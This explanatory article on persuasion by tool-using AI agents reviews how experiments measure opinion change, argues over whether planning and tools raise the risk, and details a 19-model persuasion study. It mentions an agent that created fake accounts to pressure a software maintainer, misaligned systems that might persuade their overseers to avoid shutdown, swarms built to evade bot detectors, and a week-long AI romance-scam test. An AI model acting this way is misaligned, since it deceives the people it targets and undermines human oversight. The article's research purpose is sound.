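# Persuasion by AI agents that plan and use tools, and why its growth matters for safety

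## What persuasion by an AI agent is and how it is measured

Persuasion by an AI agent is an attempt by an AI system that can plan and act, as well as talk, to change what people believe or do. Such a system is built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which has learned to write from a very large body of text. Researchers have spent several years measuring how well these models argue with people in a chat window, and almost all measurements still come from that setting. Meanwhile, developers have given the same models the means to search the web, send email and work towards a goal for hours, which some researchers expect to make AI persuasion more dangerous.

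### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. The persuadee is the person whose belief or behaviour the persuader wants to change. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits the term to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, extends it to deception, relationship-building and even the invention of new religions. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two, but not for coercion. This last definition fits the experiments best, because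 a questionnaire can record a change in someone's views without recording what caused it.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Suppose a town committee is about to vote on closing Market Street to cars. A resident who wants it closed is using rational persuasion if he shows a committee member the police figures on accidents there, and manipulation if he falsely tells her that all her colleagues have already agreed. It is harder to classify what he does if he gives her twenty true facts, all chosen because they favour his side, or shows her a photograph of an injured cyclist.

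Philosophers have not settled such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most proposed definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each has counterexamples. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the victim usually notices both. If it has to involve a trick, peer pressure doesn't count. If it includes any influence other than argument, a graphic warning about smoking counts, which seems wrong. Framing is even harder to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. The two statements carry the same information, and the surgeon has to put one of them first. A few philosophers have concluded that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will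 work, and that there is no boundary between clearly manipulative and clearly innocent influence, only a gradual change from one to the other.

Some of the usual tests for manipulation are difficult to apply to a machine. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyse AI manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with each. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, but checking this may require access to a model of the world that the system holds only implicitly. Researchers could test for covertness by asking people whether they noticed the influence, but the question itself makes people more likely to say yes. Measuring harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise, which is difficult to establish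 because people often change their minds without any influence from AI.

Another problem is that real messages mix manipulation with legitimate persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues call the distinction "hard to sustain in practice" and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which defines manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, also treats separating it from legitimate influence as an unresolved difficulty. The dispute is mostly about selective presentation, emotional appeals and pressure. Hardly anyone in it would defend inventing a fact or pretending to be someone else to win a vote. Even fair persuasion can lead to a bad result. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that good reasons can persuade someone to give a child a nutritious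 meal to which the child turns out to be allergic.

### From chatbot to agent

If the resident asks an ordinary chatbot for help with the committee, it writes a speech. If he describes a sceptical member, it also writes a letter to her. The chatbot has only the names he types in, and it sends nothing. If the letter doesn't persuade her, the next draft takes account of that only if he reports it.

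An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out with a tool, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses again. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, describes agents as models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from their environment. Willison (2025), in *Agents*, reports a similar definition from the writer Chip Huyen, in which the system plans an approach and then runs tools until it has achieved a goal.

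Given the same task as the chatbot, an agent might start by searching the council's website for the seven members and their votes on earlier traffic schemes, which it saves in a file. Two members look certain to vote yes and two certain to vote no, so it needs two of the remaining three. The minutes suggest that one of those three, a former shopkeeper, tends to influence another's vote on trade. The agent therefore writes to her first, and asks about deliveries before making any argument. She replies that lorries need the street before nine. The agent looks for towns that closed a street but kept morning deliveries, sends her two examples, notes her answer in the file and turns to the colleague who usually follows her. If she hadn't replied, it would have tried another approach.

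Several things in this story go beyond what the chatbot did:

- Memory is the file. It lets the agent pick up on Thursday what a member wrote on Monday, even if the earlier exchange no longer fits into the model's input.
- Tool use is acting outside the conversation: searching the site, sending the email. Huyen separates tools that only read from tools that change something, and for persuasion the difference is a large one. With reading tools alone, the agent would be a well-informed chatbot. Tools that write let it start a conversation that the other person never asked for.
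- Planning is choosing present messages or actions for their expected effect several steps later. The agent wrote to the shopkeeper first because of what her vote might do to somebody else's.

Writers on agents often use "planning" in a simpler sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists planning, memory and tool use as resources that developers add to a language model, and describes planning as breaking a large task into smaller ones. An agent can do that well and still be unable to predict how a letter sent today will affect a vote next week.

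Not every automated persuader is an agent. Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own steps, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps beforehand. A script that looks up each committee member, has a model write a personal letter and mails it would be a workflow. It uses tools and may persuade very well, but the model never decides whom to approach or whether to try again.

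The agent did nothing dishonest in helping the resident, and a diligent human campaigner would have done much the same. But it could also use those tools to open three email accounts and write to the committee pretending to be three worried parents.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most experiments on AI persuasion roughly follow the design of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Paid participants recruited online rate their agreement with three statements about one political issue, from 0 to 100, and the researchers average the three ratings. They then randomly assign each participant to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, a model tries to persuade the participant of a fixed position over two to ten turns of text chat. The control group has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statements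 again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average rating at this point minus the control group's, in points.

Researchers assign participants at random because people who choose to discuss an issue with an AI may differ from those who don't, perhaps by being easier to persuade. Random assignment spreads such people across both groups. The control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway, for example because participants think harder about the issue the second time they are asked. In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had the control group chat with an AI too, but on a neutral topic, so that both groups talked to an AI but it tried to persuade only one of them.

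In an invented example, twenty residents in two groups of ten rate the statement "Market Street should be closed to cars", and both groups start with an average of 48. The control group then talks about cooking and stays at 48, while the treatment group talks about the street and rises to 58. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages, 58 − 48 = 10 points. If the control group had drifted up to 51, the effect would have been 7 points, even though the treatment group's average still rose by 10.

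It is tempting to read ten points as "10% of people changed sides". The treatment group's individual ratings show why that doesn't follow. Both of the outcomes below have the same average:

| Treatment group | Ratings of the ten residents | Average | Residents above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 20, 25, 30, 30, 60, 65, 70, 80, 80 | 48 | 5 |
| After, if everyone moves a little | 30, 30, 35, 40, 40, 70, 75, 80, 90, 90 | 58 | 5 |
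| After, if two people move a lot | 70, 70, 25, 30, 30, 60, 65, 70, 80, 80 | 58 | 7 |

If everyone moves a little, opponents become milder and supporters keener, but nobody crosses the midpoint. If two people move a lot, 20% of the group has changed sides, or 40% of those who began as opponents. In a group where all ten had started at 45, ten points each would have moved all of them across the midpoint. The average shift in points always matches the percentage of people who switched only on a scale with no middle, such as a ballot where 0 is no and 100 is yes. Even there the figure is a net one, because some people may switch the other way. Simon illustrates a ten-point shift with someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

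Researchers who care about conversions therefore count them separately. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues reported both the average shift and the share of initial opponents who ended up in support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counted "belief flips" across the 50 mark separately from cases where someone neutral or already on the model's side became more convinced. It compared groups using an odds ratio. If 30 of 100 people flip after talking to the model and 20 of 100 flip without it, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80, and their ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The control group read one-sided information cards, so the study's figures show what a conversation adds to reading, and they can't be compared directly with an effect in points measured against a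 chat about a neutral topic.

In practice the calculation is a little more elaborate than a subtraction. The usual model has the form

after = a + b × before + effect × treated + error

where "treated" is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the rest. The term with "before" allows for the fact that people who start high tend to finish high, which removes a good deal of noise. The 2026 experiments added terms for the issue, for how many conversations the participant had already had, and for the individual persuader and persuadee, since a debater who talks to twenty people doesn't amount to twenty independent debaters. With ten residents per group, luck alone could easily produce ten points. Large experiments recruit thousands of people, and attach to each effect a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would catch the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions.

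### What a rating leaves out

A rating records a stated attitude, and stating one has no real consequences for the participant. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, so a few studies measure behaviour as well. Akbulut and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment, and Hackenburg and colleagues, in 2026, let people donate some of a £1 bonus to a charity. These are real choices, but the stakes are much smaller than in a vote or a decision about a person's savings. Behaviour can also differ from attitude in either direction. For example, a committee member may come to favour closing the street but vote against it to keep a promise, or may vote for it without being convinced, just to end the discussion.

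Researchers collect most ratings minutes after the conversation ends, when the arguments are fresh. To find out whether a change lasts, they have to contact the same people again, as the 2025 experiments did after one month and the 2026 experiments did after roughly five to ten months. A later survey also helps distinguish persuasion from politeness, because someone who was only being polite to the experimenters has little reason to keep it up for half a year. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in several waves, responds to the criticism that studies treat attitude change as a single end-point rather than a process.

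Everything so far concerns efficacy, which is how much attempts at persuasion or manipulation change beliefs or behaviour. Propensity is how often a model makes such attempts in a given setting. Akbulut and colleagues measured it as the share of a model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. A second language model judged the replies. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use such cues in pursuit of a hidden goal, and in the other they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

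Propensity and efficacy need not rise together. A model that tries guilt in every other message might only annoy people, and change fewer minds than one that rarely manipulates. Propensity also depends heavily on the model's instructions, so a low figure in one setting is weak evidence about another. Efficacy figures don't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a participant who changed position may have responded to a sound argument in the same conversation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure persuasive efficacy.

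For agents, the biggest gap in these experiments is that most of them study a single conversation with a chat model. The researchers choose the topic, find the participants and pay them to stay, so they do much of what an agent would have to do for itself. Linch raises a related worry about evidence from single sessions in contrived settings, and Hackenburg and colleagues, in 2026, left the effect of repeated conversations to future work. In the Market Street case, such an experiment would cover only the part where the former shopkeeper is already reading and answering. It would leave out reach, which is how many people, and which ones, a persuader gets to engage. If an agent writes to 100 residents, five reply and move by ten points, and the rest don't move, the average effect over everyone it wrote to is half a point.

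## The argument that planning and tools make persuasion more dangerous

An agent that gets only five replies from 100 residents could do better without improving a single argument. It could write to more people, choose people who are likelier to answer, or go back to the five before the effect wears off. The case for worrying about AI agents as persuaders rests mostly on improvements of this kind. It has six premises:

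1. Language models can change what people believe or do by talking to them.
2. Outside experiments, the main limits on this influence are access to people, their willingness to engage and the fading of the effect, rather than the quality of the arguments.
3. Planning, memory and tools can loosen those limits.
4. AI agents will get better at planning and using tools, and cheaper to run.
5. Human resistance and defensive technology will not improve fast enough to cancel the gain.
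6. Some of the influence will do serious harm, whether or not anyone intends it.

If all six premises are true, AI persuasion becomes more dangerous as agents improve, even if models never argue better than they do today. Experiments support the first premise well, at least among paid participants. There is much less evidence for the other five.

### How the idea developed

The worry predates capable agents. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, writers on AI safety forums began to imagine software that could produce the most convincing case for any conclusion to any audience, or coach a person through a conversation by suggesting what to say next. They thought that progress would probably be gradual and that defences would improve too, but that even a small loss of collective judgment would be unwelcome while societies were deciding what to do about AI.

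Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in more detail in the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. She argued that persuaders lack time with each person. A political party can't give every voter a charismatic friend who shares its views, but an AI companion could spend hours a day with someone. Barnes gave a 30% chance that companions about as influential as an opinionated partner would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 15% chance to a much more persuasive AI, which about half of people would come to trust above other sources, at least for a few days, even after a warning that it might lie. She called these numbers "very made-up".

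Barnes thought that if persuasion did arrive before planning, a plausible reason would be that it is easier to train. A ten-minute conversation gives feedback much sooner than a year-long plan, and at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million such conversations. She thought that once AI systems could make year-long plans, the larger worry would be that they seek power, with manipulation as one of their methods. Her essay is therefore mostly about persuaders that can't plan far ahead, while the argument about agents concerns systems that can both talk and plan.

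In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside listed advantages that AI persuaders have apart from eloquence. An AI doesn't tire, has no reputation to protect, and can encourage a patient every few days to exercise, while a doctor sees him every few months. It can also draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. But it has no body or first-hand experience, and people may distrust it. Burtell and Woodside's broadest concern was that humans could lose control as their beliefs come to depend on machines and the few people who run them.

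In the best-known forecast, made in October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and he thought this might have very strange results. Two years later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) declared him right, pointing to people who became deluded or dependent after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious, but they don't establish superhuman persuasion, because nobody compared the chatbots with a manipulative human, and the article attributes the harm largely to constant availability and agreement. By then Altman worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the podcast interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations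 with Tyler, 2025).

Altman's forecast is about how persuasive an AI can be once someone is talking to it. Much of the argument about agents would still hold if that forecast were wrong.

### Four factors that multiply

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this to chatbots and point out that AI research has mostly measured acceptance. Dividing each step once more gives a rough formula:

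total influence ≈ people contacted × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose the Market Street question goes to a referendum in a town of 20,000. An agent contacts 1,000 residents, 5% of them engage, the average conversation moves them by ten points, and a fifth of that shift remains on polling day. The total is 1,000 × 0.05 × 10 × 0.2 = 100 points, or two lasting points for each of 50 people. Here are some variations, all with invented numbers:

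| Campaign | Contacted | Share who engage | Effect in points | Share that lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5% | 10 | 20% | 100 |
| Better argument | 1,000 | 5% | 20 | 20% | 200 |
| Better reach | 10,000 | 5% | 10 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Better reach, but residents grow wary | 10,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 20% | 100 |

Making an argument work twice as well doubles the total, and making ten times as many contacts multiplies it by ten. That gain could easily disappear. In the last row, residents compare messages, realise that the same agent is writing to everybody and mostly stop answering, so the total falls back to 100. The factors affect one another, so the formula is only a rough guide.

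Reach also has more room to grow than the effect on each person. Residents who start at 48 on a 0 to 100 scale can't rise by more than 52 points, so a persuader who already moves them ten points could improve at most about fivefold. The number of contacts could grow twentyfold in this town, and far more in a national election.

Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines show how much exposure can outweigh persuasiveness. Jennifer Allen and colleagues surveyed people to estimate how headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated, then combined the estimates with the number of times American users saw each link in early 2021, according to the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered intentions more per view, but made up only 0.3% of views. Unflagged posts that cast doubt on the vaccines lowered intentions 46 times as much in total. One newspaper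 story, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, got more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts together. The totals are extrapolated from survey answers, since nobody observed who got vaccinated, but the gap is so large that moderate errors would hardly matter.

It is harder to expose people to a chatbot than to a headline, because they have to choose to talk to it. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, under 1%, said at least two things to the chatbot. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. This comparison probably favors the chatbot, because it assumes that the chatbot works as well in the real world as in a paid survey but cuts the video's effect to 1%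 of its survey value, the lowest guess from a panel of twelve experts. With the panel's median guess of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per voter.

Most of the effect also fades. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, support for a policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the shift was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points after five to ten months.

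So access, engagement and decay do seem to be the main limits on AI persuasion. That is reassuring about chatbots, but whether it is reassuring about agents depends on how much they can do about those limits.

### What an agent could do about the limits

Each of the abilities that separate an agent from a chatbot could raise at least one factor:

| Ability | Factor it could raise most | In the Market Street campaign |
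|---|---|---|
| Search | Share who engage | The agent finds residents who have complained about traffic and writes to them first |
| Accounts | People contacted | It joins local groups that keep campaigners out |
| Many copies | People contacted | It holds a thousand conversations at once |
| Memory | Share that lasts | It returns after three weeks to a resident's worry about deliveries |
| Long plans | Share who engage, share that lasts | It sends useful information for a month before it mentions the vote |
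| Learning from failure | All four, slowly | It drops opening lines that nobody answers |

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how these abilities might combine in a swarm, a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. The agents would map a social network, join key communities and write in the style of each. Their posts would vary in wording and timing, so the agents would escape the detectors that catch simpler bots. Using several false accounts could also make each conversation more persuasive, since people tend to adopt what looks like the view of those around them.

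Schroeder and colleagues compare AI swarms with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose employees ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI could remove. But it could also be that fake accounts are a poor way to persuade people. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of swarms are emerging, but there is no proof yet that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous ones.

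*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested memory and long plans more directly by studying romance fraud, in which criminals befriend a victim for weeks before asking for money. In the study, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, without being told that one was an AI. Each morning, software gave the model summaries of the earlier conversations and an agenda for the day. Another component tried to restart the chat after a long silence. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

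The sample was tiny, and some of the gap may come from the two partners recommending different apps. The volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study doesn't show whether the AI could have got them to answer in the first place. The researchers, not the AI, wrote the seven-day agenda, basing it on real scammers' playbooks. A model can evidently carry out a week-long plan with some help with memory, but devising one is a separate skill that the study didn't test.

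Long contact might also offer a way around decay. Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't have to convince anyone permanently, as long as people come back before the effect wears off. Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and half of any shift disappears within a month. With one conversation a month, the shift straight after each conversation is 10 points, then 15, then 17.5, approaching 20. Just before each new conversation, it approaches 10. This assumes that the fifth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, because most people would be tired of the topic by then.

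Learning from failure is also harder than it sounds. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms that run millions of small experiments and spread whatever works. But an agent sees replies and clicks, which may be poor evidence of what people believe. It also needs many people to detect a small improvement. To be reasonably confident that a new opening line raises the reply rate from 5% to 6%, the agent would have to send each version to about 8,000 people, so testing one sentence would take most of the town. A national campaign could reach enough people to learn this way, but an agent trying to win over one particular official couldn't.

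### One person with authority

The formula counts everybody's opinion equally. If there is no referendum and the committee decides, as in the original case, the agent needs two of three undecided members, and the other residents matter only if the committee listens to them. This route calls for a different calculation:

expected influence = chance of getting through × chance of changing the decision × importance of the decision

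If an agent has a 20% chance of getting an official to engage and then a 10% chance of changing what the official does, a single attempt has a 2% chance of success. But if copies of the agent approach 50 officials in 50 towns, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This assumes the attempts are independent, and the chance would be lower if officials warned each other.

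Average effects from experiments are a poor guide here because they don't show whether anyone changed completely. The average matters to someone trying to win a referendum, but someone who needs one cooperative insider can ignore everyone who refuses. Romance scammers already select targets this way. The 145 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described contacting strangers in bulk and dropping those who had little money or seemed hard to manipulate.

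Planning probably helps an agent more when it is trying to persuade an official than when it is trying to persuade a crowd, because it has to work out who really makes the decision, whose advice that person trusts and when the decision will come up. However, people with authority often have staff who screen their messages and colleagues who have to agree, and they are used to saying no. Criminals also don't yet trust AI with the final step. In all the insiders' accounts, senior human staff took over once a victim was ready to invest.

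### Reasons to doubt the premises

There may be a limit to how persuasive an AI can be. Barnes argues that the ability to resist manipulation must have been valuable throughout human evolution, so there should be few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's important actions in a short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also mention possible hard psychological limits. But spouses, friends and cult leaders do change people's views, and evolution is unlikely to have prepared us for an AI friend who is available at any hour and is befriending a thousand other people at the same time. A limit on the effect of one conversation also wouldn't limit the number of conversations.

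Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, raises the harder-to-answer objection that AI can't make people listen, even if it can win a debate. Participants in experiments have agreed to listen, while a canvasser first has to keep people from closing the door. Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, the effects would be visible by now, and finds no sign of them in the 2026 US midterm elections or in foreign propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

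This is good evidence that fluent text isn't enough. It counts for less against agents, because these campaigns mostly used AI to produce posts and advertisements, not to decide whom to approach or how to follow up. But that difference only explains why we lack evidence that agents make persuasion more dangerous, and isn't itself evidence that they do.

Social skill may also lag behind general ability. In tests reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), some smaller models were among the best persuaders, but they were persuading another language model, so the result may not carry over to people. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to see whether progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to tasks whose answers are harder to check. So far, it doesn't seem to have extended very far.

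Much of what an agent adds, though, is ordinary computer work, such as finding the minutes of a council meeting, remembering a reply and running a thousand conversations. Agents can get better at this work without gaining social skill. The disagreement is largely about what share of people will engage. If careful research and good timing are enough to get a stranger to answer, that share should rise as agents improve. If getting an answer takes social skill, and that skill improves slowly, most of the extra messages agents send will go unread.

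Defenders get the same tools as attackers. A resident's AI assistant could check an agent's claims, and platforms can look for statistical signs that accounts are coordinating. Hackenburg and colleagues expect online spaces to become more secure as AI grows more powerful, which would keep some persuaders out. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides are evenly matched. Social media often reward outrage and group loyalty, and honest campaigners won't impersonate people or exploit their fears.

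Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely available content filters on romance-scam dialogues, and the filters caught none of them. Those filters were built to detect content such as hate speech and threats, so one designed for scams might do much better. However, Barnes worries that people who fear manipulation will filter out anything they don't already agree with.

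### Misuse, an AI's own aims and slow damage

Persuasive agents could do harm in three ways that call for different remedies. The most familiar is misuse, in which a person uses an agent to deceive or exploit others. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways AI persuasion could concentrate influence. Large companies, campaigns and states might get the best systems first. Or everyone might have the same systems, and the companies that build them would gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could equally help a small charity against a rich opponent. Other uses have no such benefit. Schroeder and colleagues warn of thousands of false personas that adapt to a journalist's or politician's replies and harass them until they withdraw from public life.

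An AI might also influence people in pursuit of goals that its developers didn't intend. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Tadepalli notes that persuasion could matter before a misaligned system can do much by itself, because the system could get humans to act on its behalf. Its aim doesn't have to be grand. In a July 2026 test, an agent created fake accounts to put pressure on a software maintainer. A misaligned system might also try to persuade the people who oversee it and can restrict it or shut it down. Propensity matters as much as efficacy here, since a system that could manipulate people but never tries to doesn't pose this danger. Barnes judged persuasion, considered separately from misalignment, to be roughly a tenth as large a threat as misalignment. But she also suggested that about a quarter of the catastrophes that misalignment might cause would involve society-wide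 persuasion.

Finally, collective judgment could get worse even if no one intends it. Barnes expects that training assistants on customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Burtell and Woodside add that if machines do most of the persuading, human beliefs may become highly correlated with those of the machines.

Correlated errors matter because groups judge well only when their members make different mistakes. Suppose 100 residents estimate the cost of closing Market Street, and each is typically wrong by £20,000. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 20,000 ÷ √100 = £2,000. Now suppose everyone consults assistants that make similar mistakes, so that any two residents' errors have a correlation of 0.1. Each resident is as accurate as before, but the typical error of the average rises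 to about £6,600. Asking more residents would never bring it below about £6,300.

No controlled experiment can measure AI's effect on a whole society, because there is no second society without AI to compare it with. The effect might even be positive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that conversations full of information could leave citizens better informed, if the information is accurate and people can absorb it. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the effect depends heavily on what the AI conversations replace.

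## A test of 19 models and what made them persuasive

Researchers know more about how far a single conversation moves people than about the other factors that make up an agent's total influence. The most detailed evidence is a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They tested 19 models and varied the models' training, their instructions and the information they had about each person. If persuasive power came mostly from model size, the few companies that can afford the largest models would have the best persuaders, but if it came from cheap adjustments, many more people could have one.

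### Two participant counts, three experiments

The study has two participant counts, 76,977 and 42,357, because many people took part more than once. The first includes repeat participation, and the second is the number of different people. The three experiments ran in the UK from December 2024 to May 2025, with 29,560 participants in the first, 27,605 in the second and 19,812 in the third.

The first experiment compared 13 models of very different sizes on ten political issues. It also produced conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o on hundreds of other issues. The second experiment used those conversations as training material to test ways of making models more persuasive. The third focused on the most advanced commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine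 minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

### What a hundred times more compute would add

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model before post-training. The smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, took about 7 × 10²¹ operations and moved people by 1.2 points. Grok-3 took roughly 64,000 times as many, by outside estimates, and moved people by about 9 points.

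Across 17 models without any special training in persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. For the first experiment, their fitted line is

effect ≈ 1.4 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C)

where C is training compute in units of 10²¹ operations. GPT-4o's estimated C is 38,100, whose logarithm is 4.58, so the line predicts 1.4 + 1.59 × 4.58 ≈ 8.7 points. The measured effect was 8.4.

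A hundredfold increase in compute would add 1.59 × log₁₀(100) = 1.59 × 2 ≈ 3.2 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.3. That would raise the most advanced models of early 2025 from 10.6 points to about 13.8, making them noticeably more persuasive, but hardly in a new way. A developer would need about two million times as much compute to gain ten points from compute alone.

The slope looks quite different if one separates the models by how they got their post-training:

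| Models | Points per tenfold increase | 95% interval | Points per hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | 3.2 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 | 3.7 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 | 0.6 |

The researchers post-trained the open models themselves in the same way, so those models differ mainly in size. Each developer of the other models used its own private methods. Compute may have stopped mattering much at their scale, or differences in post-training may hide its effect. Unfortunately, there are too few of these models to tell, and they include the most capable ones.

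### Gains that don't need a larger model

Several other changes added about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, and most of them cost far less:

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred times more compute (predicted) | 3.2 | 2.1 to 4.3 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
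| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Perhaps the most striking result came from an update to GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions, which are probably the same size, and found the newer one more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and the much larger Grok-3. OpenAI doesn't publish its post-training methods, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference or whether anyone at the company intended it. Among newer models, persuasiveness also varies by developer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

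The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training of their own. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made almost no difference. The other used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This is planning in a limited sense, because the system picks each reply for its expected effect on the person's final opinion. But it doesn't work out what the person will say next, and it can only reply.

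This selection raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough for a good laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, the 51% gain in the study's headline. The small model matched the older GPT-4o, at about 8.5 points in the same experiment, but not GPT-4.5, at 11.4. The result therefore supports a weaker claim than Hackenburg's statement, in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that very small models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. Also, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was far too large for a laptop. A small reward model might do nearly as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

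Changing a model's instructions takes even less effort. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts, and the most effective was an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think did no better than the plain instruction. Recasting the argument in terms of the person's moral values did slightly worse, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. These results are only weak evidence against the persuasiveness of patient, friendly agents, because nine minutes is a short time to win someone's trust and, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, people may find an AI less empathic than a human.

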